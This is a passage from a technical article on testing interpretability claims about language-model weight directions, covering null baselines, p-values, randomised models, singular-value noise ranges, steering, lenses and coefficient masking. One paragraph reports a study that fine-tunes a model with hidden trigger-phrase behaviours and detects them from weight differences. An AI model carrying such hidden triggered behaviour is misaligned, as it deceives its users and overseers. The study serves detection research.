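1. Before reading any lists, fix the matrices, the ranks, k, the preprocessing, the score and the null. Include both ends of every direction.
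2. Produce the real and null lists with the same code, and merge word variants in both.
3. Shuffle all the lists together and remove anything that identifies their source.
4. Have the formula or rater score every list. Raters should also see some lists with a planted theme, which measures how many real themes they miss.
5. Calculate a p-value for each real list.
6. Correct for the number of lists.

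For step 5, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula. If b of B null scores are at least as high as the real score, then

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

The added ones prevent a p-value of zero. With 20 null lists, the smallest possible value is about 0.048. The formula gives a valid permutation test if, under the null hypothesis, swapping the real list with any null list would not change their joint probability.

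Step 6 depends on the claim. To limit the chance of any false positive among 49,152 lists to 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about one in a million for each list. That requires at least 983,039 null scores. A computer can calculate that many NPMI scores, but collecting a million human ratings is impractical.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more practical because it limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted lists. Suppose 10,000 of the 49,152 lists have p-values of 0.01 or less. If every list were meaningless, about 490 would have p-values that low by chance, so the researcher can accept all 10,000 and expect no more than about 5% of them to be false positives. If only 600 lists had reached 0.01, most of them could be false positives. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Tests of the two ends of one direction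 may be neither, so a cautious researcher would also check the result with a stricter variant.

Broader claims require fewer tests. To test whether a head's lists are coherent overall, the researcher can average the scores of its 128 lists and compare that average with the averages for null heads. Testing every head this way takes 384 tests, and 7,679 null heads are enough for the Bonferroni correction. Testing whether GPT-2's lists as a whole are more coherent than chance takes only one test.

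A language model used as the rater needs its own bias checks. Showing it the same list twice, with the tokens in a different order, gives an idea of how consistent its ratings are. It is also important to vary the worked examples in the prompt, because they strongly swayed GPT-3. The researcher should report the chosen prompt's false-positive rate on the null lists next to its pass rate on the real ones.

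### What randomised models have shown

Since 2025, several studies have applied popular interpretability methods to models with random weights or to random directions. Most of these studies test probes and sparse autoencoders, but they show how much a result can depend on the null it is compared with.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond. To look for similar errors in AI research, the paper trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal vectors, and compared trained models with 100 randomised versions.

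For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised models. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the randomised models. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the vectors of Pythia-160M, and this time the randomised models kept their trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last randomised layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better.

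The same reasoning applies to token readouts. The unembedding already groups related tokens, such as "dog" and "puppy", so a null should keep the unembedding fixed. Only coherence beyond the level found under that null should be attributed to the component.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested automatic labels for sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a language model describe what activated each feature, then scored each description by how well it helped to identify text that activated the feature. In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones, whether or not the randomised models kept their trained embeddings. A control that used fresh random noise as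 the embedding for every token scored close to chance, so the scoring procedure can detect a complete lack of structure.

The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. They also found that the range of tokens a feature responds to still differed in the larger models. Features in randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A description such as "the word 'dog'" can be accurate without reflecting anything the model learned. This is another reason to merge word variants in token readouts and to ask what kind of theme a list has.

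Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoders instead of the model. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, and random guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures how well the features can be used to change one fact about an entity without changing others.

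| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.87 for a baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained version. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues note that a large dictionary inflates the probing result, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance. Searching 49,152 token lists for a good one has the same problem.

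Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained version was still significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing, 20 of 30 for editing and all 30 for variance explained. The soft-frozen directions are also only partly random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of a vector's squared length free to change. That is enough for training to give the vector a cosine of about 0.6 with some useful direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector is extremely unlikely to be able to match a given feature exactly, but it can be useful without an exact match. Under a tighter limit of 0.95, which by the same reasoning allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a useful direction, editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64. High scores therefore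 don't require well-learned directions, although the fully frozen versions did clearly worse at editing.

The covariance-matched directions explained more variance than the uniform ones (0.57 compared with 0.43) but were no better at editing. So the choice of random directions can change the result considerably on one measure and hardly at all on another.

### Which singular values depart from noise

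Random matrix theory provides a null for singular values instead of token lists. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no greater than n, and fill it with independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, nearly all its singular values lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, the range is 0.64 to 1.92. Singular values outside it suggest that training has changed the matrix in a structured way. A square matrix has a lower limit of zero, so only its large singular values can fall outside the range.

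Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied this test to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The attention query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the range. Some MLP matrices had singular values both above and below it. Those of the attention output matrices were mostly within it.

They then compared each matrix's read directions with the principal directions of its input, the directions along which the layer's activations vary most independently. For each read direction, they took the highest cosine with any principal direction. In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, this cosine exceeded 0.5 for the read directions with the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower for those in between. Chance would give a maximum of about 0.12 in BERT's 768 dimensions. The vectors whose singular values look unlike noise therefore tend to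 match the model's activity on text.

Staats and colleagues also removed singular values a tenth at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth harmed the model's predictions most, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing some of the middle tenths. The later version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that removing values outside the noise range does far more harm than removing values within it. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten. A readout that stops at the first 30 or 50 directions would miss the singular vectors in that tenth.

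A drop in accuracy after removing singular values doesn't prove that the layer had learned anything, though. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at random values. Removing most of those layers' singular values reduced accuracy to chance, while a fully trained network kept nearly all its accuracy after the same treatment. Later layers can learn to depend on the details of a random matrix.

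The result for attention output matrices can be reconciled with the readable lists from GPT-2's OV matrices, even though the output matrix is the part of a head that writes. Staats and colleagues studied models other than GPT-2, and they factored the output matrix of a whole layer, not the OV matrix of one head. Their overlap measure covers read directions, which for this matrix lie in the space inside the heads, while a token readout uses the write directions. Singular values also don't determine singular vectors. If someone replaced a Gaussian matrix's write directions with readable ones but kept its singular values, the Marchenko-Pastur test would give the same result. The test therefore can't justify discarding a vector because its singular value is inside the noise range, or trusting its token list because the value is outside that range.

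### What beating a null leaves open

If a list scores higher for coherence than a good null, its tokens are more closely related than chance would explain, but that doesn't show that the label is right. "Journals" and "things in print" may both fit the top ten tokens, and a coherence score doesn't distinguish between them. One way to test a label is to give it to a rater who hasn't seen the list and ask them to pick out the tokens ranked 11 to 30 from among frequency-matched decoys.

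Several incompatible descriptions can also pass the same test against chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and considers it a deeper problem than false positives, because more data or a better p-value doesn't remove it. An SVD and a decomposition that doesn't require orthogonal directions could both produce significantly coherent token lists from the same matrix, but with different themes. The test would support both sets of lists without showing which set of directions, if either, the model uses as units.

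A coherent token list also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a feature by the evidence they need. A feature that people can describe well may still play no part in the model's computation, and the stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring what happens. The nulls for token lists all concern where a direction points, so a direction could beat every one of them and still have a coefficient close to zero on all ordinary text.

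## Whether the list predicts the direction's effect on the output

Researchers can test a token readout by steering, which means adding the write direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The logits of the tokens at the top of the list should rise, and those of the tokens at the bottom should fall. This almost has to happen when researchers add the direction just before the unembedding, but it often doesn't when they add it in an early layer, because many later layers still process the result.

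### Direct and total effects

Let h be the final residual stream vector and r the number that the final normalisation divides it by. Adding α times a write direction w changes the divisor to r′, and the logits change by

(α/r′) W_U(g ⊙ w) + (r/r′ − 1) × (old logits)

Here g is the normalisation's gain, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the old logits exclude the part that comes from the normalisation's offset. In GPT-2, w also has to be centred first. The first term is the readout times a number that is positive when α is positive, so it ranks the tokens in the same order as the list. The second term rescales all the old logits by the same factor. If the divisor grows by 5%, a logit of 20 falls by about 1, which may outweigh a small positive score in the readout. The rescaling matters little when αw is short compared with h.

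The formula gives only the direct effect, the part that reaches the unembedding without passing through later layers. The total effect also includes everything the later layers do in response. For a small change, each later layer responds roughly linearly, adding Ax when its input changes by x. With n later layers, the final residual stream changes by α times

(I + Aₙ) … (I + A₂)(I + A₁)w

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each route through or around the layers. With 20 later layers there are about a million terms, and the direct effect is one of them. Many of the others may be tiny, but nothing in the write direction itself shows which.

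In the toy model from the start, the first write direction, w = (0.8, 0.6), has the readout "dog, puppy". The table gives the total effect of w for four possible responses by one later layer, without normalisation and with α = 1.

| The later layer adds | Total change in the final state | Tokens that rise most |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.8, 0.6) | dog +3.0, puppy +2.8 |
| −0.8w | (0.16, 0.12) | dog +0.6, puppy +0.56 |
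| −1.5w | (−0.4, −0.3) | tax +1.4, invoice +1.2 |
| 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 2.2) | puppy +3.6, invoice +1.2 |

In the second row, the later layer cancels most of the direction, but the list still ranks the tokens correctly. In the third, the layer cancels more than the whole direction, so the direction ends up promoting paperwork. In the fourth, the layer responds to the direction by writing something else. Attention layers can also carry the direction to later positions, where a test that measures only the next token would miss its effect.

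### A steering test in Gemma-2-2B

Manvi and Tajreen tested the prediction on their tiled write directions in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. For each direction, they calculated a score for every token using the unembedding and an approximation of the final normalisation. They then added the direction to the residual stream at a strength of 2 and recorded the change in every logit at the last token of a text, averaged over up to eight texts. They compared the ranking of tokens by score with the ranking by logit change using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range of the average correlations within each group of layers, with layers numbered from 0.

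| Layers | W_out of the MLP | Attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the earliest MLP layers, the readout has almost no correlation with the direction's effect on the logits. Millidge and Black also found few readable lists in GPT-2's earliest MLP layers. The correlation doesn't rise steadily with depth. For MLP layers it falls again after layer 12, and for attention it is no higher in layers 18 to 24 than in layers 9 to 12.

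The last layer's correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks. No layers follow the last MLP, so the algebra above nearly guarantees a high correlation for any direction, including a random one. Manvi and Tajreen report no results for random directions on this test, so their result shows that the path to the output is short but doesn't show that the component's directions are special. The last attention output still passes through the last MLP, which may be why its correlation is lower.

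The test has other limits. It uses only eight texts, and the tiled directions are not the singular vectors of the whole matrix. A strength of 2 may be far from what the component writes in practice, and the coefficient on real text may be negative. Gemma-2 also normalises each component's output and applies a gain before adding it to the residual stream. Manvi and Tajreen add their directions after that step, so the vector they add can differ from the one the model would add.

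They report that both matrices passed in every layer, but the threshold is so lenient that the correlations themselves are much more informative than the pass rate. A matrix passes if the correlation is 0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variation in the ranks, or if the predicted and measured top 20 overlap by 0.05, which takes only two shared tokens. Layers 0 to 5 don't have to pass at all.

A stricter version would use strengths and signs taken from coefficients measured on real text and include random directions of the same length. It would also report how much the listed tokens rise, because Spearman's correlation gives the top ten tokens no more weight than any other ten of Gemma's 256,000.

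### Lists that describe the input

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined the listed tokens directly. They studied sparse autoencoder features rather than singular vectors, but read them the same way. They took 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, listed the top 20 tokens for each feature's direction, and gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

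In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both.

One feature in layer 8 has a list of spellings of "primary". It responds to that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is about 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 with a list of "hair" tokens had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The two lists are equally easy to read, but only the "hair" list matched the output. The "primary" list shows the word the model is processing, which later layers turn into a prediction of what comes next.

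An early component's write direction could work like the "primary" feature. Its list would be coherent and might correctly describe the information the component passes on, but it would be false to say that the component promotes the word "primary".

A feature's depth in the model is only a rough guide to whether its token list predicts its effect on the output. Even among features from the later layers, choosing those with high output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in each generated text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Measuring the output score takes only one extra run of the model per feature.

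A direction added at an early layer can also reach the output nearly intact. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) added a word's unembedding vector to the last token's residual stream in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They scaled the added vector to the length of the residual stream vector. From layer 6, 7 or 8 onwards, depending on the task, this made the word the model's top prediction for at least 90% of prompts, while random vectors did so for at most 4%.

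This is consistent with the near-zero correlations in Gemma-2-2B. Zahedi and colleagues pushed very strongly along the direction that best matches one chosen word, and their test required only that this word rank first. A singular vector usually matches its top tokens much less closely, and Manvi and Tajreen's correlation depends on the whole vocabulary.

### How much reaches the logits in ordinary use

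In steering, the researcher chooses the strength. Oh and colleagues instead measured what MLP channels (individual MLP neurons) do at the strengths they reach on ordinary text. They covered all 294,912 channels across three 405-million-parameter models that differ only in their random initialization.

For each channel, the researchers collected the positions in the text where it was most active. At those positions, they estimated how much its output would change the inputs of neurons in later layers and how much it directly changed the next-token logits. They counted a direct change in the logits as material if it was at least a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. Language models then sorted the channels into classes using these measurements and descriptions of the text.

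About 71% of the channels acted through later layers and did not materially push the logits. About 8% pushed the logits materially, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers. Another 10% pushed them only slightly, and almost 8% formed a separate family for subjects such as numbers and dates. A second language model agreed with the family labels for about 92% of a sample.

These shares depend on the threshold. Across all families, 10.6% of channels exceeded the threshold of 0.25, compared with 16.8% for a threshold of 0.2 and 7.0% for 0.3. The census measures channels at their most active. Of the channels with a material push at that peak, only 31% still had one at the 99th percentile of their activity, and 1% at the median.

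Oh and colleagues also tested how much of a channel's effect persists through later layers. They scaled the channel's activity up and down by half and compared the response of later neurons with the response predicted from the direct path alone. In the next layer, the actual and predicted responses matched almost perfectly. About 60% of the predicted response remained four layers on, and about 20% twelve layers on. For the channels with the strongest pushes, which are mostly near the output, about three quarters of the direct effect on the correct token's logit remained. For the channels with the most strongly coupled input and output vectors, less than a tenth of it remained.

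The direct effect sometimes has the opposite sign from the total effect. In a separate set of eight-layer models, Oh and colleagues removed each layer's strongly coupled channels and measured the change in the correct token's logit, first along the direct path alone and then with the later layers responding. The two estimates had opposite signs in 8 of 24 cases. In those cases, a researcher who relied on the direct path would have concluded that the channels helped a prediction they hurt, or the reverse.

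All these figures are for single channels, not singular vectors. A write direction of W_out combines the outputs of many channels, whose small effects on the logits may add up or cancel. The share of singular vectors that affect the output could therefore be quite different from 8%.

### Directions that work although their lists are unreadable

Conversely, a direction can have a strong effect on the output even though its list is meaningless. The clearest example is a function vector, a direction that makes a model carry out a task, such as giving a word's plural, without examples in the prompt.

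Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made function vectors for 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the model's average state on prompts with correct examples of the task minus its average state on prompts without examples. Nadaf added the vector to the last token of prompts without examples, at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and reported the accuracy at the best strength and layer. Across the models, accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 for plurals and from 0.82 to 0.98 for past tenses.

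The readouts gave almost no sign of this. Even for vectors with an accuracy above 0.90, the top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". Depending on the model, an average of only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens matched a correct answer to any of the task's questions. The one partial exception was the task of giving a word's first letter, where about 82% of the vector's top tokens in the base Llama model were single characters, though not the right letters.

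A low share of correct answers is unsurprising in itself. A vector for "give the capital" need not list capitals, because the right one depends on the country. But it could have listed words like "capital" and "city", and the fragments it lists instead don't point to the task either. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions that later layers act on. This is consistent with the vectors often working best in early layers. For capitals in the base Llama model, the best layer was on average about the sixth or seventh of 32.

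Nadaf also used the logit lens to look for the answers in the unsteered model's state. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering was 88% accurate, but the correct capital was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. Steering succeeded but the lens failed in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, and both succeeded in 58.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret because steering and the lens are scored differently. For most tasks, steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens readout counts only if it gives the answer's first token immediately. Even after steering, the lens scored at most 0.078 for capitals. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's actual next-token prediction, so such a low score suggests that many correct answers started after the first generated token, or began with a different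 token from the one Nadaf looked for. The readouts of the vectors themselves don't depend on this comparison.

Function vectors come from a model's activations, not from an SVD, so the result doesn't show how often singular vectors behave like them. But as with GPT-2's QK matrices, a direction shouldn't be discarded just because its token list is unreadable.

### Lenses that allow for later layers

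An ordinary readout treats a direction from any layer as if it arrived at the unembedding unchanged. Two later methods first apply a matrix to the direction to approximate the effect of the skipped layers.

The older one is the tuned lens, from 2023. For each layer, it trains a map Ah + b from the state h so that the unembedding gives predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. To read a write direction, a researcher would use A and leave out b, because b is the same for every direction. But A captures which states tend to come before which predictions, whether or not the states cause the predictions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a consequence that other researchers had found: when a model has to work out an intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead.

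Nadaf tried a tuned lens on the function vectors, and the share of correct answers in their readouts rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%. However, this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it couldn't undo a rotation, which is one of the main things later layers might do to a direction.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It doesn't train on the model's predictions. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in a function's output for any small change in its input. Here the input is the residual stream at one layer, and the output is the final residual stream at the same and later positions. For a single position, it is the product of brackets derived above, with attention's routes from other positions added. This matrix differs from text to text, so the lens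 averages it over a corpus to get one matrix J for each layer. The readout of a write direction becomes

W_U(g ⊙ Jw)

When J is the identity, this is the ordinary readout. Petrowitsch and colleagues computed J from 300 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each passage takes one forward pass and one backward pass per residual-stream dimension, but J has to be computed only once per model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) already reads directions this way and reports both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

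Averaging makes the lens practical, but it favours directions whose effects are consistent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the length of Jw is the product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect, its consistency across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. If a direction raises the logit of "dog" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the effects cancel in the average. The lens would then give "dog" a score of zero, even though the direction changes its logit in every context.

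Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain that J would be the best linear predictor of the average present and future final state if the states at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, with a few extremely large values. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this adds an error. In Qwen3-8B, they found that both this error and the error from treating the later layers as linear grow with distance from the output. The lens is therefore least accurate in early layers, where the ordinary readout most needs correcting. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens gave the most informative words between about 38% and 92% of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noisy ones before that.

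In early layers, a write direction can score highly for "dog" in the ordinary readout and near zero in the Jacobian lens, or the reverse. The ordinary readout compares the direction with the token's unembedding vector, while the Jacobian lens compares it with Jᵀ times that vector. Zahedi and colleagues measured the cosine between these two vectors for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B and found that it averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

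They also found that each vector was better for a different purpose. The unembedding vector could make the model output a word immediately from the early layers, while the Jacobian vector reached the same success rate only from layers 22 to 30. The Jacobian vector was better at changing what the model reasons from. In prompts that ask for a country's capital, they swapped one country for another at the country's own token. The model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs with Jacobian vectors at layer 20, compared with 2% with unembedding vectors at the same layer.

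On antonyms and translations, swaps using the Jacobian vectors succeeded for at most 7% of pairs, while copying in the whole state from a prompt with the new word succeeded for 80% to 88%. At a word's own token, the lens ranked the word lower if it had many dictionary senses. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because such a word's effect depends on context.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the lenses on singular vectors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales after a trigger phrase, and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They read the leading write directions of the difference, with both signs, and checked how high a word for the behaviour ranked. The Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when they combined all layers, because it raised the same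 unrelated tokens in many layers. The leading directions of the unembedding can have a similar effect in an ordinary readout.

A refined version, the J++-lens, improved the combined result in all 12 settings and put a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of them. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar states, then weights the groups so that the lens finds the intermediate step in a set of questions with known answers. Its better lists therefore depend partly on labelled examples.

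This comparison scores a list by whether it contains a word the researchers already knew to look for, not by whether it predicts how the logits change. Repeating Manvi and Tajreen's steering test with both readouts would measure how well each one predicts that change. The test would need text from outside the Jacobian lens's corpus and steering strengths that the component reaches in practice, because for very small changes on that corpus the lens gives the average effect by construction.

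## Whether the direction is active when the behaviour occurs

A token readout lists what a component could write, but finding what it writes on a given text requires the coefficient. Gentile and colleagues similarly describe a head's singular vectors as the features it can extract and write. A head may rarely use one of these features, or may use it equally on every input.

### Measuring what a component writes

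On an input x, one SVD term adds

σ(r·x)w

to the residual stream. Since w has length one, σ(r·x) gives the size and sign of what the term writes, and it is called the term's contribution below. For an attention head, the coefficient is a sum over token positions:

r·x = α₁(r·x₁) + α₂(r·x₂) + …

Here α₁ is the head's attention to the first token and x₁ is that token's normalised residual stream vector. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary", where the dot product is 0.9, and 20% on the first token, where it is −0.3. "Mary" contributes 0.72 and the first token contributes −0.06, so the coefficient is 0.66. A token that matches the read direction well adds nothing if the head doesn't attend to it.

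Recording contributions takes one run of the model per text:

1. Choose prompts on which the behaviour occurs, and contrast prompts that differ from them as little as possible.
2. Run the model and save the head's attention weights and the vectors it reads. These need the same preprocessing as the matrix, so if the SVD includes the bias, each input needs the extra constant 1. For W_out, save the neurons' values after the nonlinear function.
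3. At the position where the behaviour occurs, compute r·x for every term and multiply it by the singular value.
4. Check that all the terms together add up to the component's actual output.
5. Report the mean and spread of each contribution on both sets of prompts, with the sign.

Because the write directions are at right angles to each other, the squares of the contributions add up to the squared length of the output. Cho and colleagues use this to calculate how much a head writes when it reads a given word. The squares also give each term's share of the output, so a term with a contribution of 3 in an output of length 5 accounts for 9/25, or 36%.

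The contrast prompts should use equally specific words. In Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues scored 800 words by how much each one changed the model's answers to 150 questions. Words that changed the answers more, such as famous names, also tended to have larger projections onto the leading read directions of the OV matrices. A higher coefficient for "Newton" than for "he" may therefore reflect how specific the word is rather than any link between the direction and physicists.

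QK matrices need two coefficients per term, because each term multiplies the singular value by one dot product with the query token and another with the key token. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* split attention scores this way in 2024 and contrasted the approach with static analysis of the matrices. Franco and colleagues also subtract the average score of the other tokens before splitting a score into terms, since attention depends only on how a token's score compares with the rest. In their small test model, the contributions were larger when the concepts the head had learned to detect were more strongly present in the input.

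### Eight pronoun directions in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues measured coefficients for directions whose token lists contain pronouns. Their prompts come from a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". The table gives six of the eight directions they list. Singular directions, layers and heads are numbered from 0, so SV0 is a head's first singular direction. The difference is the singular value times the absolute gap between the two mean coefficients.

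| Direction | Top tokens include | Singular value | Mean coefficient, "he" prompts | Mean coefficient, "she" prompts | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7, SV0 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.42 |
| Layer 10, head 9, SV0 | her, she, She | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.46 |
| Layer 10, head 9, SV1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 5.93 |
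| Layer 9, head 7, SV1 | His, his, He | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.04 |
| Layer 11, head 8, SV6 | his, His, him | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.56 |
| Layer 6, head 3, SV30 | they, They, Them | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 0.38 |

The first two directions have almost the same readout, and anyone choosing between them by singular value would pick the one in layer 11. But that direction contributes 22.07 × 0.755 ≈ 16.7 on masculine prompts and 22.07 × 0.774 ≈ 17.1 on feminine ones, so it pushes towards "her" about equally even when the right answer is "he". The direction in layer 10 contributes −2.5 on masculine prompts and 6.0 on feminine ones. The difference between its contributions on the two kinds of prompt is 20 times as large as for the layer 11 direction, although its singular value is less than half as large.

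The layer 11 coefficient carries a little information about gender. Its two means are about one standard deviation apart, so if the values are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would classify about 69% of prompts correctly. The means for the layer 10 direction are more than 20 standard deviations apart.

The bias may explain why the layer 11 coefficient is so steady, because the read direction's extra entry for the bias adds the same amount to the coefficient on every input. Recording the coefficient with and without that entry would show how much of the 0.76 comes from the bias.

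The signs also change how some labels should be read. The "his" direction in layer 9 contributes about 1.0 on masculine prompts and −4.0 on feminine ones, so its direct effect is mostly to lower "he" on feminine prompts. The "they" direction in layer 6 has a negative coefficient on both kinds of prompt, as do the other two plural directions on the full list, so their direct effect on these prompts is to lower the plural pronouns.

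These figures measure lengths in the residual stream, not changes in logits. To calculate the direct effect on the choice of pronoun, a researcher would multiply each contribution by the difference between that write direction's scores for "she" and "he", then apply the final normalisation.

### Learning which directions a task needs

Measuring eight directions is easy, but GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. To find the ones that matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues gave every term in every matrix a mask, a number m between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the masked term writes

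σ(r·[mx + (1 − m)x′])w

where x′ is the input the same component receives on a corrupted prompt, one with a small change that alters the right answer. With m = 1, the term works as usual. With m = 0, it writes what it would have written on the corrupted prompt.

They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the masks to minimise

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ × (sum of the masks)

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero if they are identical. The second part penalises keeping a direction. With λ at 0.00015, training tends to drop a direction when swapping in its corrupted value raises the divergence by less than that amount.

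Ahmad and colleagues tested the masks on three tasks. In the indirect object task, the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone. In the greater-than task, it has to complete an end year so that it comes after a given start year. The third is the pronoun task. They counted a direction as kept if its mask ended above 0.01. Exact match is normally the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same top prediction.

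| Task | Directions masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is the strongest. On the greater-than task, the masked model makes the same top prediction as the full model only a third of the time. Many years are correct answers, so a small shift in probabilities can change the top year without making it wrong, but the masks don't preserve the model's exact choices.

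The masks also keep more directions than the percentages suggest. Based on the ranks of its matrices, GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions to mask, so the pronoun masks keep about 1,200 and the indirect object masks about 3,200. Ahmad and colleagues also report sparsities of 98.7% to 99.5%, but those figures include directions that the low rank of the attention matrices already excludes.

Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned selections give a substantially lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or keeping random ones. They give no numbers, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Like the layer 11 direction, this result is evidence that a large singular value doesn't make a direction relevant to a task. It is weaker evidence that singular vectors are the right units. The masks were trained to lower the divergence on these tasks and the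 other selections weren't, so the masks should do better in almost any set of axes. A fairer test would be to rotate the singular vectors at random, train masks on the rotated directions with the same objective, and check whether the model then needs more directions.

### What a near-zero mask means

The "herself, Her, her" direction in layer 11 ended with a mask of 0.000013. Ahmad and colleagues explain that its coefficient hardly differs between masculine and feminine prompts. This matters because masking replaces the direction's contribution with its contribution on a corrupted version of the prompt. On a masculine prompt with a feminine corrupted version, a mask of zero replaces a contribution of about 16.7 with one of about 17.1, so the direction still writes nearly the same amount and the mask has little effect on the model.

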